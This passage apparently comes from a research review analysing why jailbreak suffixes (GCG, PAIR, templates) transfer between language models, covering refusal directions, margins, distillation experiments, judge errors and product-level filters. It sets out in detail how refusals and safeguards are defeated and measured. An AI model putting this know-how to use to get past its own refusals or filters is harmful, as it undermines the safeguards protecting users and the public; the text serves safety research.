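The survey of 20 models can't show whether similarity causes transfer. Developers who train on similar text might also use similar examples of refusals, and those examples could be why the same prompts work on their models.

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity themselves, using distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on replies from another (the teacher). They used three teachers, each with a student from a different family, and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included refusals that the student had written beforehand, because training only on harmless answers can weaken a model's refusals. They never asked the teachers to respond to a harmful request.

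Similarity on harmless prompts rose early in training and then levelled off. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training Qwen 2.5 14B on answers from Gemma 2 27B. With lists of 100 neighbours, this means the number of shared neighbours per prompt rose from about 44 to about 59. In a control experiment, distillation between two Llama models of different sizes barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they already had so much in common.

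After distillation, transfer from student to teacher rose for all three pairs, both for altered prompts that were strong on the student and for new GCG suffixes optimised on it.

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the student. The teacher's margins stayed the same, so the higher success rates can't come from an easier target. The student also couldn't have copied the teacher's refusals, because its training data contained none. Training on harmless answers made prompts that worked on the student more likely to work on the teacher. Transfer must therefore depend partly on representations that models use for ordinary requests, and similar refusal training can't fully explain it.

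It's less certain that the change in internal representations was the cause. Distillation also makes the student write like the teacher, and the GCG searches used the distilled student's own compliant replies as their targets. Those replies were probably closer to the teacher's natural wording than the original student's replies would have been. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that, on Gemma 3, using a target opening that suits the model can make a suffix considerably more universal. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed collection of altered prompts, but the set of prompts that counted as strong changed as the student changed, so the comparisons before and after training cover different prompts.

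Distilling the same student from an unrelated third model would be a useful control. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, the cause would be extra training in general. The conference version of the work is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The distillation results support that claim as a partial explanation, since they show that the same harmless training can increase both similarity and transfer.

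### Agreement about what to refuse

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, more directly compared models' tendencies to refuse. For each model, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts using activations at the end of the prompt. The activations came from a middle layer, the first where the two groups separated clearly. They used the probe's output as a refusal score and checked whether different models' scores put the same new prompts in the same order.

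The rank correlations between models were often close to 0.90. They averaged about 0.60 when the scores came from the first layer instead, and about 0.85 when they came from the last. The scores are therefore most similar across models after the models have processed the meaning of a prompt and before they compute the exact words of a reply.

The correlation of 0.90 overstates how closely the models agree within each group of prompts, because the test mixed harmful and harmless ones. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and two models both score every harmful prompt above every harmless one but rank the prompts within each group at random. Their overall rank correlation would still be about 0.75. With the same split and the same separation between groups, an overall correlation of 0.90 corresponds to about 0.6 within each group. That would still be substantial agreement, similar to the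 correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 that Hughes and colleagues found for how many random tries a request needs on different models.

Chen and colleagues also compared the harmful prompts alone, by finding the main pattern in how each model's activations varied from prompt to prompt. These patterns were similar across models too, but they could reflect the subject or length of the requests rather than refusal. Similarly, the probes were trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, so the models may be more alike in how they represent harm than in how they represent refusal.

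### Related representations and different directions

Suffixes can transfer perfectly between two models that have different refusal directions. Suppose two models each compute two numbers from a prompt, one for harm and one for length. The first stores them as (harm, length) and the second as (length, harm), and both refuse when the harm number is above a threshold. Any suffix that lowers the harm number enough will work on both models. But their refusal directions are perpendicular, (1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) in the second, so subtracting the first model's direction from the second model's activations would change length instead of harm.

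*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a result of this kind for two simple networks that compute the same outputs through different representations. It also reports that direct changes to one language model's internal representations stopped that model from refusing but did not work on other models. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that text attacks transfer because all language models receive text in a shared form. In models that also accept images, a separate component converts each image into the model's own internal format, so an optimised image behaves more like an internal change and usually fails to transfer.

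The two models in the example differ only by a rotation and a reflection of their coordinates, and real models may be related in a similar way. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan) tests this on models as different as Llama 3.1 8B, which uses attention, and Falcon-Mamba 7B, which doesn't. It runs the same prompts through both models, finds the rotation that best matches one set of activations to the other, and uses that rotation to carry a harm detector from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. On a type of request left out of the fitting, the detector scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 75% of the time, compared with 78% for a detector trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, the figure fell to 33%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

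Bosco and Srinivasan also mapped refusal directions from one model to another and ablated them in the target model. In six pairings, this removed refusals about as well as ablating the target model's own direction, while a random direction had much less effect. The effect was weaker in one other type of model. The evidence for a shared refusal direction is weaker than the evidence for shared harm detection, because the ablation test used a more flexible map than a rotation. The researchers acknowledge that such a map can partly reconstruct the target model's own direction from the prompts used to fit the map.

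Transfer between models therefore supports the view that they represent text, and probably harm, in related ways. It doesn't show that they refuse along the same direction, or even the same number of directions. For example, model A might rely on one direction and model B on three. A suffix that lowers all three projections in B could also lower the one that matters in A, but a suffix found on A might leave two of B's projections unchanged and fail there. This would produce the same one-way transfer as a difference in margins.

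## Can success rates alone tell one geometry from another?

A suffix may transfer poorly because the target model has a wide margin or because it refuses along more directions. Success rates on a single model are ambiguous in the same way, and collecting more of them doesn't always show which explanation is correct.

### Three geometries with one success rate

Suppose a random change to a prompt moves it along each refusal direction by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A refuses along one direction, and a request lies 1.28 units inside the refused side. A random change moves the request out of the refused side 10% of the time.

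Model B refuses along two independent directions and complies only if the change crosses both boundaries. If the request lies 0.48 units inside each boundary, a random change crosses each one 31.6% of the time and both 0.316 × 0.316 = 10% of the time. Qwen 3 8B may work this way, since ablating one direction had little effect on it.

Model C also has two directions, but a change succeeds if it crosses either boundary, as might be the case in a refusal cone. With margins of 1.63 units, a random change crosses each boundary 5.1% of the time and at least one of them 10% of the time.

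All three models have the same success curve, 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which reaches 65% after 10 tries and 99.5% after 50. A million tries would measure the 10% chance of success per try more precisely but wouldn't show which model produced it. Testing many requests doesn't help either, because each geometry can produce any chance of success with suitable margins.

Making the random changes stronger is more informative. The last column of the table shows the results when every change moves the prompt twice as far.

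| Model | Margins | Success rate | Success rate with doubled changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one direction | 1.28 | 10% | 26% |
| B: must cross both boundaries | 0.48 and 0.48 | 10% | 16% |
| C: must cross either boundary | 1.63 and 1.63 | 10% | 37% |

These differences depend on the assumption that random changes have no average effect. Random text might instead push a prompt towards refusal, for example because it looks suspicious. If the margin in model A were 0.61 and the changes pushed the prompt 0.67 units towards refusal on average, model A would also give 10% and then 16%. A researcher couldn't tell model A from model B using those two numbers.

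Some features of the geometry have no effect on a model's outputs. Suppose an activation has two entries, (a, b), and the next layer uses each to decide whether to refuse. The directions for a and b are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. If the model stores (a, a + b) instead, and the next layer subtracts the first entry from the second to recover b, every reply stays the same. But the directions are now (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) makes the general point that any invertible linear change to a layer's activations leaves the outputs unchanged if later layers compensate for it. Outputs alone therefore cannot show whether two refusal directions are perpendicular.

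A linear change at least preserves the number of directions and keeps flat boundaries flat. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output probabilities are nearly the same but whose representations are related by a non-linear map, which can bend a flat boundary.

These results show what is possible, but training may rarely produce such awkward cases. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared eight models' internal representations of meaning with their behaviour in word tasks. Tasks that forced an explicit comparison recovered part of the internal similarity structure from text outputs alone, while open-ended tasks recovered less. The study wasn't about refusal, but it suggests that well-structured tests of behaviour can reveal more than a count of successes.

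### What each account predicts

The table compares four accounts of why suffixes work. The entries are what one would expect on the simplest version of each account.

| Evidence | Single direction | Cone | Attention takeover | Forced opening | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded scores | Rise gradually | Rise gradually, whichever direction the prompt moves along | Rise gradually as the suffix gains attention | Rise gradually, but some replies agree and then refuse | Slightly |
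| Universality | Broad, with the same requests easy for every suffix | Broad, but different suffixes may solve different requests | Broad, because the suffix can hide any request | Limited to requests that suit the same opening | Partly |
| Transfer to other models | Best to models with narrow margins | Less even, since models may rely on different directions | Poor to models without attention | Best to models that normally open replies that way | Yes, but margins also affect transfer |
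| Resistance after training | Rises or falls together for all attacks | Training may block one route and leave others | Improves for suffixes but less for rewritten requests | Improves greatly if the model learns to refuse after agreeing | Yes, most clearly |

The accounts can also be true together. The single-direction and cone accounts describe what keeps a model refusing, while the attention-takeover and forced-opening accounts describe how a suffix stops it from refusing. For example, a suffix could lower the projection onto a single refusal direction by taking over attention.

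Graded scores are the least useful for telling the accounts apart. A search keeps only changes that raise the score, so a successful search produces a steady rise under any of them.

Universality is more informative if researchers record which suffix worked on which request. If each suffix moves every request the same distance along one direction, a suffix that works on a hard request must also work on every easier one. Finding two suffixes that each work on a request where the other fails would rule out this simple account, but not a single-direction account in which the distance a suffix moves a request varies with the request.

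### Resistance after training

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compared models at different stages of training. They ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps per request. The attacks were GCG, PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the request) and a set of hand-written templates. The table gives success rates as judged by Llama 3.1 8B.

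| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example replies | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 4B, after extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

In Tulu 3, later training made all three attacks more successful, as one would expect if it had narrowed a single margin. (Meade and colleagues found the opposite pattern across other models, with preference-optimised ones harder to attack, so the type of training doesn't determine the result by itself.)

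In Qwen 3, safety training nearly doubled GCG's success rate while lowering PAIR's. A change in one margin shared by all attacks would have moved both rates in the same direction. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks and so didn't prepare the model for GCG's strings. On that reading, the model has at least two routes to compliance, and training narrowed the one PAIR uses while widening the one GCG uses.

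But GCG also optimized for one fixed opening to the model's response. If safety training made that opening more likely, ten steps of GCG would succeed more often even if the refusal directions and margins stayed the same. So even the evidence on which the accounts differ most has more than one explanation.

### Prompts, judges and random replies

A hand-written prompt around the suffix can hide a refusal direction. If the prompt always crosses one of model B's two boundaries, the suffix only has to cross the other, and the success rate rises from 10% to 32%. Model A's success rate also rises to 32% if a prompt moves its request 0.80 units towards compliance, which reduces the margin to 0.48.

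Judging errors can be larger than the differences in the table of three geometries. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested automated judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. It measured recall, the share of harmful replies that a judge flags, and precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. The reported success rate is then:

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision

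A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would overstate the success rate by about 17%. Three general language models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the success rate measured with one of them could be anywhere from about 6% to 80% of the true rate.

Replies that mix refusal and compliance are particularly hard to judge. In the study, adding harmless framing to harmful replies, without changing the harmful text, changed each language-model judge's verdict between 57% and 100% of the time. Much of this effect came from putting a single sentence of refusal at the start. Mixed replies are also the main evidence for or against a forced opening, so judges may be least reliable on the replies that matter most for testing that account.

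Replies that a judge wrongly flags as successful attacks add up over many tries, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether newer attacks succeed more often or just exploit their judges better.

The 10% could also come from randomness in the replies, since a model might comply one time in ten however the prompt changes. Sending successful prompts again helps to separate this randomness from the effect of the changes. Every success would repeat if a prompt's position fully determined the reply, but only 10% would repeat if the changes had no effect. Researchers need to compare repeat rates one request at a time, because most successes come from easy requests, and those would repeat more often anyway. They may not be able to switch the randomness off on a commercial service, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo's log-probabilities.

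### Filters around closed products

A request to a commercial chat product may fail because the product blocked it, not because the model refused. OpenAI describes a safety approach for its Astra models that combines trained refusals, classifiers separate from the model's replies, and later detection of misuse. Some of these classifiers use the model's activations, so a search that encountered one would be exploring the classifier's boundary in activation space, which may differ from the refusal boundary.

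A product with a filter can behave just like model B, but with the second boundary outside the model. If the model complies with 32% of altered requests and the filter independently lets 32% of those through, the overall success rate is about 10%.

A filter can hide how often the model itself refuses. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, compares versions of the model with the same weights checkpoint but different safeguards. On one benchmark of hazardous biology tasks, an early version with the biology classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Every version with full production safeguards also refused every request. A search against those fully safeguarded versions would have recorded only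 failures, whether the underlying model refused almost always or almost never.

In some of the remaining replies, the early version of the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and continued with the task, rather than simply complying. SecureBio still considered this a risk because a user could apply the same help to the dangerous input.

Anthropic sells one model as two products. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same arrangement. A search that succeeded on Mythos and failed on Fable would therefore be evidence of different safeguards, not different weights.

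Results from different kinds of attack tests aren't interchangeable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate evaluations for static and multi-turn attacks. A static set of prompts gives a success rate but doesn't show how small changes to a prompt affect the score.

A product's refusal behavior can also change during a search. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to attacks had worsened. If a search continues through such an update, its results come from two different systems.

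### What a failed search shows

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, drew conclusions about geometry from the success or failure of different searches. They changed GCG to lower the projection onto Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction instead of making an agreeable opening more likely. This method needs gradients and activations, so it has far more information than a black-box search. They ran it for 200 steps on Llama 2 7B and tested the resulting suffixes on new requests. The table gives success rates for some of their methods under three ways of judging the replies.

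| Method | No refusal phrase found | Llama Guard | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower the projection at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Lower it at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Ablate the direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread across layers and tokens because lowering the projection everywhere gave the highest success rate apart from ablation. That rate comes from the first column, which is a poor measure of compliance. Even without a suffix, it counts 39% of requests as successes, while the other two judges count none. The order of the two activation-guided methods is reversed under the HarmBench judge, but the difference between 4% and 1% is too small to support either conclusion. The researchers also acknowledge that lowering the projection everywhere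 may simply give the optimiser more useful gradients.

Llama 2 often complies when the refusal direction is ablated, but suffixes aimed at the same direction almost never made it comply. The suffixes may not have lowered the projection far enough in 200 steps, or text may be unable to lower it as completely as ablation does. Success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

According to the paper's abstract, larger models resisted both activation-guided attacks and suffix attacks within a limited computing budget. But the activation-guided experiments used only Llama 2 7B. Cakar and colleagues compared model sizes using Soft-GCG, a faster method that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually turns them into real ones. It optimises the model's output and doesn't use the refusal direction. After 500 steps on each Gemma 3 model, the success rate by phrase matching was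 100% for the 270M model (which had become incoherent), 58% for the 1B, 34% for the 4B and 0% for the 12B.

They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in more dimensions, perhaps after an abrupt change as models grow. Wollschläger and colleagues found larger refusal cones in larger models, which is consistent with this. But a wider margin along one direction would be enough to explain the result. In the toy random search, a request with a margin of 10 took about 450 evaluations and one with a margin of 20 took 900. A search that stopped after 500 would nearly always succeed on the first and fail on the second, so doubling the margin could reduce the success rate from near 100% to near zero without changing the number of directions.

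The settings might also have suited some models better than others, since Cakar and colleagues chose them partly from trials on Llama 2. They mention that Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the optimisation harder, but all Gemma 3 models share that vocabulary, so it can't explain the trend with size. Ben-Tov and Sharif found suffixes that work on Gemma 3 12B, so the 0% means only that one search found none in 500 steps.

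The apparent effect of model size on resistance can also depend on the attack. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while that of hand-written templates fell only from 99% to 94%. GCG took 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the larger model, but much of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large rather than from taking many more steps. If the templates push prompts well past the boundary, a moderately wider margin would barely affect their success rate, even if both attacks work along the same direction.

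Larger models may also need fewer training examples to learn to resist attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained models of different sizes against attacks until GCG succeeded at most 10% of the time, while accuracy without an attack stayed within 2 percentage points of its starting value. The number of examples needed scaled as model size to the power −0.42, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many. With equal amounts of safety training, a larger model could end up with a wider margin. Models trained only against random tokens did not reach the target at any size, so training against a weak attack may leave a model open to a stronger one.

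A failed search usually provides only weak evidence that a model has several refusal directions. Suppose one direction and several directions are equally likely beforehand, and a search with a limited budget fails on 60% of models with one direction and 80% of those with several. A failure then raises the probability of several directions from 50% to only 57%. A failure would be stronger evidence if the search rarely failed on models with one direction, but researchers can check this only by testing the search on models whose geometry they already know.

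### Combining searches with measurements

Searches can still help researchers study geometry if they don't rely on outputs alone. On an open model, they can run a search and also measure the activations, and each kind of evidence can rule out explanations that the other leaves open.

For example, suppose the success rate rises from 10% to 16% when the random changes double in strength. This fits both model B and the version of model A in which the changes push towards refusal. A researcher who knew which direction to measure could tell the two apart by measuring the average change in projection.

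Real search results correlate with differences in activations, though this doesn't show that the differences cause success. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, the three most successful suffixes on a model greatly reduced the cosine between the prompt's activation and the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

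Controlled changes in training can provide causal evidence, as the distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues did for transfer. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the idea to a defence. It extracts a direction associated with the new training, then adds it to the original model and subtracts it from the trained one. If that direction accounts for the defence, adding it should make the original model refuse attacks, and subtracting it should make the trained model comply again. In Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b, the interventions worked partially or only one way, and none of the strengths tested switched the behaviour cleanly. Training may have changed more than one direction in these models, or the right strength may not have been tested.

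A direct test of whether search records reveal geometry would need models whose geometry differs in a known way. Labunets's case study suggests how to make them, since repetitive openings in the training refusals seemed to confine refusal to fewer dimensions. The test could go as follows:

1. Train two copies of the same open model to refuse the same requests, one with repetitive openings and the other with varied ones.
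2. Ablate directions one at a time to find out how many each copy needs to keep refusing, and continue only if the numbers differ.
3. Adjust the training until both copies comply with 10% of randomly altered requests, so that the basic success rate is no help in telling them apart.
4. Run the same random searches on both copies, without a hand-written prompt or filter, at several strengths of random change. Have people check a sample of the replies.
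5. Give the results to a second team that hasn't seen the activations, and ask it which copy has more refusal directions.
6. Measure the activations with and without each successful suffix, before the reply begins. Then restore the refusal projections and the attention weights to their original values separately, and see which change brings refusal back.

In the fifth step, the researchers test the search record on its own, and in the sixth they test why the suffixes worked. If restoring one projection brings back refusal in the first copy but several are needed in the second, the suffixes are affecting the directions that training created. If refusal returns only when the researchers restore the attention weights, attention takeover is the better explanation. They could test for a forced opening by writing the agreeable words into the reply themselves, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with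 GCG suffixes.

One pair of models wouldn't be enough, because the second team would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. With twenty pairs, a team guessing at random would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. A team that could identify the right copy 80% of the time would reach that score in about four out of five experiments.
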